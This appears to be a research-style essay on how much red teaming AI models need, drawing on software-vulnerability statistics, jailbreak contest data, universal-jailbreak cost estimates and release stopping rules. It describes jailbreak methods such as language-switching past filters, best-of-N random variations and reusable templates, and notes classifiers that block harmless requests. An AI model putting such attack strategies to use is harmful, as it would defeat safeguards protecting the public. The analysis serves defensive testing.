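In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter responded to Rescorla with more accurate dates for when each flaw entered the code. The database Rescorla used often didn't record that a flaw was also in older versions of a program, which could make an old flaw look new. Ozment and Schechter instead dated flaws by reading the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They took the version released in May 1998 as their baseline and followed it for seven and a half years.

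Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already in the baseline version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period (95% confidence interval: 43 to 73) to 28 in the second (18 to 38). The decline was statistically significant by the sixth year. It was also slow, since half of these flaws went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws, leaving about 42. In its usual form, though, the model sets no upper limit on the number of flaws, so the percentage is hard to interpret. The shape of the fitted curve is more informative. Total finds grow with the logarithm of time, as they do in the 40-flaw example and in Böhme and Falk's data, while the exponential models that Rescorla favoured didn't fit.

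Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of the hours or skill behind the reports. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously, because in the records of the Mozilla and Tomcat projects, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The projects may have added staff because there were more flaws to fix, or the extra staff may have let them fix more.

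At least 61% of the lines in the last OpenBSD version studied had not changed since the baseline, so anyone attacking the current system was still mostly attacking old code. This counts against the idea that researchers had simply lost interest in the old code.

The result also doesn't show that projects less careful than OpenBSD were improving. Ozment and Schechter picked OpenBSD because a failure to find improvement there would have suggested that less careful projects weren't improving either. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both projects became less vulnerable with age, although the developers' newer code wasn't necessarily more secure than their older code.

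On balance, finding flaws seems to deplete them, but only over years, and at least in software that developers maintain carefully. Rescorla's data are consistent with a decline too slow to detect.

### A straight line in an AI contest

Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's successful attacks against the number of attempts in Gray Swan's late-2025 prompt injection contest, and the lines were nearly straight. This seems to contradict the evidence that returns fall, but only if each success is counted as a separate discovery. In that case, the last thousand attempts would have been about as productive as the first thousand.

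But most successes were not separate discoveries. Suppose a tester finds out on the first day that the library chatbot's filter checks only English, and then asks for a different ending in French every hour for 100 hours. The tester's successes rise in a straight line to 100, but they all belong to one failure class. In the contest data, each reworded version of an attack also counts as a separate success.

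Their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro show that most successful attempts broke the model in a scenario where somebody had already broken it. About 8.5% of 19,600 attempts succeeded, or nearly 1,700. Only 37 scenarios counted towards the results, so at most 37 successes can have been the first in their scenario, and the other 98% were repeats. Some of the repeats may have exposed new weaknesses, but a plot of the number of scenarios broken would have flattened long before the end of testing.

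Reusing successful strategies can even make a curve steeper. Several models began to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have discovered effective strategies at that point and started to reuse them. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, sharp rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many targets.

Reusing a strategy kept working partly because nobody fixed the models during the contest, so contestants could keep exploiting the same weakness until the last day. A bug hunter, by contrast, usually can't collect a second bounty for a flaw that the company has fixed. Gray Swan also released the scenarios in waves, which gave participants new and possibly easy targets as the old ones were running out.

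Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, so they could have plotted a better curve, showing how many strategies had succeeded at least once after each thousand attempts. Even that curve wouldn't count failure classes, because two strategies can exploit the same weakness and one strategy can exploit several. The published graph supports only the narrower conclusion that people with a working method could keep using it at a steady rate against models that didn't change.

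### Success after repeated attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes and colleagues sent models thousands of random variations of each harmful request and counted the request as a success if any reply complied. With 10,000 variations per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models that are now long out of date. The negative logarithm of the success rate after N attempts approximately followed a power law, a × N^(−b), with constants a and b for each model. A researcher could therefore fit the curve to a small number of attempts and predict the success rate after many more.

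The power law was puzzling because the chance of failing every time should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that it does shrink exponentially for each individual request. The average over many requests falls more slowly because a small share of requests are extremely hard, and they account for most of the average once the attacker has succeeded on the rest.

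This follows the same mathematics as the discovery curve. If the example's 40 flaws are replaced by 40 harmful requests, and each hour by one attempt at every request, the success rate is 3% after one attempt, 19% after 10, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000.

The similarity makes it easy to confuse the two curves. An attacker who gets an answer on the 9,000th attempt has shown that the model's refusals are unreliable, but may have exposed only the same weakness as the first success. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. A company that suspends accounts after a handful of suspicious requests makes it much harder to try 10,000 times, even though the model is no more likely to refuse each attempt.

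### The price of a universal jailbreak

In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,000 random combinations of techniques on four leading models, including Grok 4.5. The last column gives the expected cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in a single domain for an attacker who screens candidates.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Average spending per jailbreak | Expected cost of a first one |
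|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | $102–206, except in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | $307–581, except in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is probably reliable for this kind of attack, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Timm and colleagues varied the threshold for a universal jailbreak, the amount of screening and several other settings, and the order of the models never changed.

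The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent per success, but the $14,200 is a statistical bound. Timm and colleagues calculate it from the highest success rate compatible with finding nothing, about three in 1,000. The bound depends on how many combinations they tried as well as on how strong the safeguards are. If they had tried 10,000 combinations and still found nothing, the same method would have given about $142,000. The bound is also $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search found no universal jailbreaks for either model.

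The bound is the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates, although screening cut the typical cost for Grok from $925 to $164. If $14,200 is really the price without screening, it is fairer to compare it with Grok's $925. The gap is then at least fifteenfold, rather than the 245-fold gap between $14,200 and $58.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker would "likely need to spend more than $14,000" to find a universal jailbreak in one of the two strongest models this way, if one exists. This is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less than the average. If the average were exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would succeed within $1,500.

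Timm and colleagues also raise the estimated price when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another, because they regard one large target as harder to hit than many scattered ones. This adjustment seems mistaken for an attacker who draws at random and needs only one jailbreak. If 63 of 1,000 combinations work, the attacker needs about 16 draws on average, however similar the 63 are. Similarity matters more later, when the developer blocks the first jailbreak and the attacker needs another that the same fix doesn't block.

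All these prices are for random search. FAR.AI's experienced red teamer succeeded on Gemini with 231 of 500 combinations, or about one in two, compared with one in 56 for random draws. The expert found no successful attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either, so those models' lead doesn't depend on the attacker being unskilled. It may depend on the attacks being fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods, which they left out because of the cost, can be particularly effective against the strongest models.

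Even for Grok, we can't treat the $58 as the cost of finding each new failure class. FAR.AI drew at random from a fixed pool and nobody repaired the model between draws, so successes would accumulate at a steady average rate even if they all exploited one weakness.

### Where software is a poor guide

In both software and AI, some failures are far easier to find than others, and searchers differ in which ones they find easy. These differences are enough to make returns fall as testing effort grows. How far returns fall, and how long the benefits of testing last, may be quite different for AI models than for software.

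A software flaw can usually be reproduced once someone knows the steps, but models often give different replies to the same input. Many of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran failed the second time on the same model. If an attack works one time in five, a tester who tries it once will probably discard it. Finding such an attack takes about five times as many tries as finding one that works every time.

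Randomness also makes it harder to confirm a fix. If an attack worked 10% of the time before the fix, it has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row even if the fix did nothing. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

Fixes are also less predictable than the discovery curve implies, because the curve is based on the assumption that repairing a flaw removes it and leaves the others unchanged. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly, because companies block attacks that circulate widely, so they built new attacks that used the same underlying mechanisms. That approach works when a company has blocked one attack but left the weakness in place. In the 40-flaw example, an attacker with 100 hours finds 3.3 flaws if a tester has already spent 100 hours and every flaw the tester found was fully repaired, but 17 if each repair blocked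 only the tester's exact attack.

A fix can also remove failures that no one has found yet. A filter that blocks a whole class of jailbreaks may stop some that would have taken testers thousands of hours to discover. The discovery curve then understates what the testing achieved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, yet researchers consistently find new ones. This could be because most fixes are narrow, or because fixes are broad but there are very many classes of failure. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to count how many old attacks, and how many new variants of them, each fix stopped.

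Retraining may be the largest difference between AI models and OpenBSD. Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same for more than seven years, so fixing a flaw in 1999 still made the system safer in 2005. An AI company can replace its model within months, and the new one may have different weaknesses. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall.

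If a new model had an entirely new set of 40 flaws, the next 100 hours of testing would find 17 of them instead of 3. The red team would again find flaws quickly, but so would an attacker. A rise in findings after a release can therefore mean that the model has become less safe rather than that the testers have improved.

Retraining a model doesn't always undo the gains from earlier testing. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none in the newer models from the same two companies. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Davies, describing AISI's tests, likewise attributes most of the progress to effort and investment rather than to smarter models. A company can carry a separate filter over from one model to the next, much as OpenBSD kept its old code. Testing should therefore keep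 more of its value if it improved such filters than if it only changed how one model was trained to refuse.

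## How much red teaming does a frontier model need before deployment?

Testing has to stop before anyone can be sure that no failures are left. Residual risk is the chance of harm from the failures that remain. To judge whether it is low enough to release the model, a developer can look at how often tests succeeded, how often different testers found the same failures, and how long they searched without finding anything.

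### Three estimates of what remains

Suppose a developer sends a model 300,000 independent harmful requests and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 100,000. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would still produce 10,000 failures in a billion similar requests.

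The bound is weaker if the judge misses failures. At the 24% miss rate of the automated judge in FAR.AI's tests, the same clean record would be compatible with about 13,000 failures per billion. The bound is much weaker if the requests resemble one another. If the developer made all 300,000 by rewording 300 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 300 trials, which would make the bound about 1 in 100.

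Attackers also keep changing a request until it works, and then they share it. A type of attack that makes up one in a billion requests during testing could become common the day after somebody posts it online.

Good–Turing estimation uses the failures testers have already found to estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a new class. If testers have made 1,000 successful attempts, and 50 failure classes appear exactly once among them, the estimated chance that the next success belongs to a new class is 50/1,000, or 5%. This is because any one of the 1,000 successes, had it come last, would have been new only if no other success belonged to its class, which is true of 50 of them.

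The 5% is a share of successful attempts, so if 3.2% of attempts succeed, as in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, testers would need about 625 more attempts on average to find a new class. The estimate also doesn't measure how many classes are missing, because the 5% could come from one fairly common class or hundreds of rare ones.

Payment rules can distort this estimate in either direction. If half of the 1,000 successes are variants that one contestant submitted for extra prizes, leaving them out doubles the estimate to 10%. If a bounty pays only for the first report of each class, people have little reason to report a class again, so nearly every class appears once and the estimate approaches 100% however thoroughly people have searched.

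Attackers break the Good–Turing assumption once the developer repairs the known classes, because they stop using attacks that no longer work. All of their later successes come from new classes or faulty repairs, so a low percentage measured before the repairs is weak evidence about those successes.

Capture–recapture began with biologists, who tag some of the fish in a lake and later check what share of a new catch has tags. Suppose one team finds 40 failure classes and a second finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team found 30% of the first team's classes. If it also found 30% of all classes, there are 100 in total, of which the two teams found 58 and missed 42. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, since an overlap of 12 is compatible with a total of roughly 75 to 145.

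The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that all classes are equally easy to find. If ten classes are instead so easy that both teams always find them, the teams' remaining 30 and 20 finds overlap by only two. That overlap implies 300 harder classes, which raises the estimate of unseen classes from 42 to 252. The method can also overestimate. If one team mostly tested biology and the other mostly tested cybersecurity, they would share few classes even if almost nothing remained to be found. Even an accurate count wouldn't give an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker needs only one unseen class and may search in a way that neither team tried.

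### The release calculation

Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at that constant rate, 10,000 hours of effort would produce 2.7 on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−10,000/3,700), or 93%. A model with 200 million users would receive 10,000 hours of effort if only one in 100,000 of them spent five hours trying to jailbreak it.

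Suppose the developer wants to show that the attackers' chance is below 5%. If testers search for T hours and find nothing, the rate could still be as high as 3/T, with 95% confidence. Attackers who spend A hours have less than a 5% chance only if the rate is below 0.051/A. The testers therefore need to search for about 58 times as many hours as the attackers without finding anything. The table shows the requirement for other levels of acceptable risk, with labour at $100 an hour.

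| Highest acceptable chance of a jailbreak | Testing hours per attacker hour | Testing hours if attackers spend 10,000 | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 43,000 | $4.3 million |
| 20% | 13 | 134,000 | $13 million |
| 5% | 58 | 584,000 | $58 million |
| 1% | 298 | 2,980,000 | $298 million |

OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5. Even if testers had spent all of those hours looking for one kind of jailbreak and found none, the result would support the 5% claim only for attackers who spend a combined 86 hours. If testers find a jailbreak and the developer can't tell whether the fix removed the weakness or only blocked that attack, the required ratio of testing hours to attacker hours rises from 58 to about 92.

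Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. If attackers accomplish a tenth as much per hour as testers, because testers are more skilled or can see which safeguard stopped them, the multiple falls to about six. Suspending suspicious accounts also slows attackers down. The developer may have other evidence, such as the record of an earlier model with the same filters. But attackers may have better tools a year after the release than the testers had before it.

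The calculation shows how much testing a developer needs to demonstrate a model's safety from testing alone, but the model could be much safer than the developer can prove.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers ran into this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But showing by testing that an aircraft meets it, with 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

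Less ambitious targets also require a lot of testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Between those two points, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold, while failures became 3.7 times as rare. As in the 40-flaw example, the frequent faults had shown up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

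Two of their warnings apply directly to AI. Test cases must resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when the users of most concern are trying to do things the developer didn't expect. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. If a developer retrains a model or replaces a filter a week before launch, some of its earlier evidence no longer applies.

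Faster computers later made very long tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing software and the program that judges the results are reliable. Likewise, the results of OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search are only as reliable as the software that scored the answers.

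They also reject a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. When the evidence falls short, they see three options: not deploying the system, deploying it with limited confidence, or accepting a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. An AI company or government can't use an estimator to decide how much risk is acceptable.

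### Forecasts from smaller tests

A model with a clean record might still have answered some of the refused requests on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the chance of such answers to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate the chance that each request produces the harmful behaviour, either by sending it many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Then they look at how the highest chances rise as the number of requests grows.

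Suppose the worst request in a typical hundred works once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in a typical thousand works once in 1,000. These chances are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to shrink by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the worst of 10,000 requests will work about once in 180 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 49.

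The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten worst requests in tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, then used it to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The requests asked older Claude models how to make dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

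This method gets much more from a small test than the zero-failure bound does, but it relies on the same assumption about attackers. The test requests and the later requests came from the same generator, and Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model receives billions of requests. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide when to move on from one type of attack to another, but it is weak evidence that the model is ready for release.

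### A fixed minimum of time

The simplest stopping rule is to give testers a set number of days. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most evaluations. This wording is closer to a benchmark than a requirement, though *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a requirement. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign it because regulators will presume that companies that follow it comply with the AI Act.

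The code also asks companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also do so if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

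Evaluators have often had less than 20 days with a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI and the safety lab Apollo Research had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. In autumn 2026, SecureBio had longer with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model in its pre-release report described earlier. SecureBio received the first versions 16 working days before the release, but didn't receive the corrected versions until the end of the second week.

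A minimum period is easy for outsiders to check, and it protects testers' time when a company wants to launch before a rival. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities with existing tools, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Deeper access to the model can make up for some of the missing time, for example by letting evaluators read its internal probabilities instead of sampling thousands of replies.

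The rule's weakness is that days don't measure effort. Twenty working days could mean 160 hours from one tester or 16,000 hours from a hundred. If no failures were found, 160 hours of testing would support the 5% claim for attackers who spend about 3 hours, while 16,000 hours would support it for attackers who spend about 270 hours. A long wait also delays the benefits of a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

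Other parts of the code may matter more than the 20 days. Under the code, companies should give evaluators adequate staff and computing power, test safeguards under attack, and match the skill of the criminals who would plausibly misuse the model. A company could meet the time benchmark with a small, inexperienced team, but not these other conditions.

### Stopping when new failures become rare

A developer could instead test until, say, fewer than one in 20 successful attacks reveals a new class of failure. This ties the budget to what testers find, so a model with many unexplored weaknesses gets more testing than one whose testers keep finding the same failures.

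The rule works best on models that are easy to break. In Anthropic's bounty, only one attack on the production version of the safeguards got answers to six or more questions. With a single success, the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. A second success in the same class would cut it to zero, even though two successes provide almost no information about what remains to be found. Strong safeguards may never produce enough successes to make the estimate reliable.

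A developer could also meet the target too easily. Testers who earn money for every success will mostly adapt known attacks, so a smaller share of their successes will belong to new classes, even if many classes remain undiscovered. The developer can make the rule safer by applying it to several groups with different skills and payment rules, and by restarting the count when someone introduces a new method. The developer also needs a separate limit for severe failures, because one new way to get help with a biological weapon matters more than ten new ways to get mildly offensive text.

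### A target cost for attackers

FAR.AI's price of a universal jailbreak suggests a third rule, under which the developer keeps testing and improving the safeguards until an attack costs more than the likely attackers can pay. This rewards the developer for making attacks harder as well as for searching longer. It also doesn't require perfect safeguards, which are probably impossible.

Establishing the cost of finding a universal jailbreak is expensive, though. To show with 95% confidence that finding one costs at least $1 million on average with a given search method, a tester must spend about $3 million on that method without finding any, and the result applies only to that method. FAR.AI's figure of over $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only random combinations of known techniques. Before the release of GPT-5.6, AISI's experts needed only hours to find some universal cyber jailbreaks, although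 they may have had better access than a criminal would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list GPT-5.6 Sol among the models for which people have found universal jailbreaks.

Attackers can also share jailbreaks. If a hundred people use one that cost $14,000 to find, the cost works out to $140 per person. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-funded person who might publish the method, not that of the average criminal.

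FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which describes attacks that every frontier model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, other developers already use all of the necessary defences, so no company could plausibly claim that the standard is too hard to meet. FAR.AI warns that passing doesn't make a model secure. It argues for a shared minimum because an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so security depends on the weakest model the attacker can access. If so, another $1 million of testing would often do more good on a weak model than on the best-defended one, provided the weak model is capable enough to be dangerous.

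### Monitoring and fast fixes after release

A developer could also test less before release and rely more on catching attacks afterwards. Suppose attackers spend 10,000 hours a year and find a jailbreak every 3,700 hours. If each one works for two weeks before the developer blocks it, the model is exposed for 38 days a year. If the developer blocks each one after a day, the model is exposed for less than three days. Blocking jailbreaks 14 times as fast reduces total exposure as much as making them 14 times as rare, and may be much cheaper.

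With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines testing before release with classifiers, monitoring and rapid fixes. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, although it admits that some customers dislike this. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

Fast fixes work only for failures that the developer hears about. Many companies offer no good way to report a jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even well-connected researchers get no guarantee that a company will act and no say in when. They add that a company may fear acknowledging a report because the record could help people who sue it for negligence. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but its success depends on AI companies' cooperation.

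Some harm also can't be undone. If a model leaks a customer's emails, fixing it within a day protects everyone else, but a fix comes too late once the model has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon. It makes sense to rely on fast fixes for frequent, limited harms and to require much more testing before deployment for rare, catastrophic ones.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer can't recall them, monitor their use, or force anyone to install a fix. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A determined attacker therefore doesn't need a jailbreak, and spending more hours looking for them would reveal little about the risk. Testers should instead measure what the model can do without safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues consider permission to retrain the model especially valuable for this. One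 compromise is for the developer to offer the model through its own servers for some months first, which gives attackers time to reveal weaknesses while the developer can still switch it off.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was taken off the market in June 2026 because of a dispute over a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

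Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the order and calls it the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

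The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags more harmless coding requests. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic restored public access the next day.

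Nearly all of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. It says the government's letter didn't explain the concern. Its comparison with other models is still persuasive, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers could already get the same help from a weaker model. The government's testers had examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they considered both extremely strong.

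More hours of testing would probably not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic had told the public to expect narrow jailbreaks and had looked mainly for universal ones, but the government acted on a narrow one. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all frontier releases. The release calculation supports this, because narrow jailbreaks are easier to find than universal ones, and even thousands of hours of testing that find no universal jailbreak can't rule one out. Even if the total was 10,000 hours, it would support the 5% claim only for attackers who spend no more than about 170 hours in total.

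The episode also shows another way to reduce risk without more testing. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attack that barely got past them would get only low-risk help. Anthropic believes all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this type. The drawback is that the classifiers sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work.

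Afterwards, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, access to their safeguards, and technical staff to help test them. It also asked for regulation that applies the same rules to all frontier developers. Neither the promise nor the request sets a legal minimum. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners addresses the disagreement more directly, because a developer and a government could use it to agree before launch on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

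### How to split a budget

Suppose a developer has $1 million for red teaming and must divide it among a paid engagement, a bounty and a competition. The split is best when the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good. Otherwise, the developer could gain by moving money to the one where an extra dollar does more.

If each doubling of spending adds a constant number of failure classes, as it roughly did in Böhme and Falk's software tests, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to that number divided by the amount already spent. The best split therefore gives each arrangement a share of the budget proportional to the number of classes that a doubling adds, multiplied by their average severity. Only classes that the other two arrangements would miss should count. The figures in this table are invented.

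| Arrangement | New classes per doubling | Average severity | Product | Share of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid engagement | 3 | 4 | 12 | $600,000 |
| Bounty | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | $250,000 |
| Competition | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | $150,000 |

In this example, the competition finds the most classes but gets the least money, because most of those classes are minor. A company that makes an email agent might rate prompt injections as far more serious and give the competition the largest share.

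The developer could get real figures by spending $20,000 on each arrangement, then another $20,000 on each, and counting the classes found only in the second round. The counts will be unreliable with so few finds, so the developer should start with a fairly even split and adjust it as results arrive. The developer must also pay for a competition's scenarios, judges and website before anyone can enter, so a very small competition may be a waste of money.

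A bounty's share of the budget is the amount the developer expects to pay. If there is a 25% chance that someone will win, $250,000 covers a $1 million prize on average, although the developer must be able to pay the full amount. A prize that large could attract experts whom OpenAI's current $50,000 prize doesn't. If nobody wins, the money remains available for the next model.

The order of testing also affects its value. Paid testers can start on an early version and find the faults in the grading and interface that would otherwise spoil a bounty, as they did in Anthropic's 2024 round. The bounty should cover a version close to the final one. A competition can run last, or after release, when secrecy matters less. The developer should also reserve some money for testing its fixes, ideally with people who didn't find the original failures and so may try different variants.

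Automated search will take part of the budget in all three arrangements, and small tests can help allocate it. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between many attacks from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.
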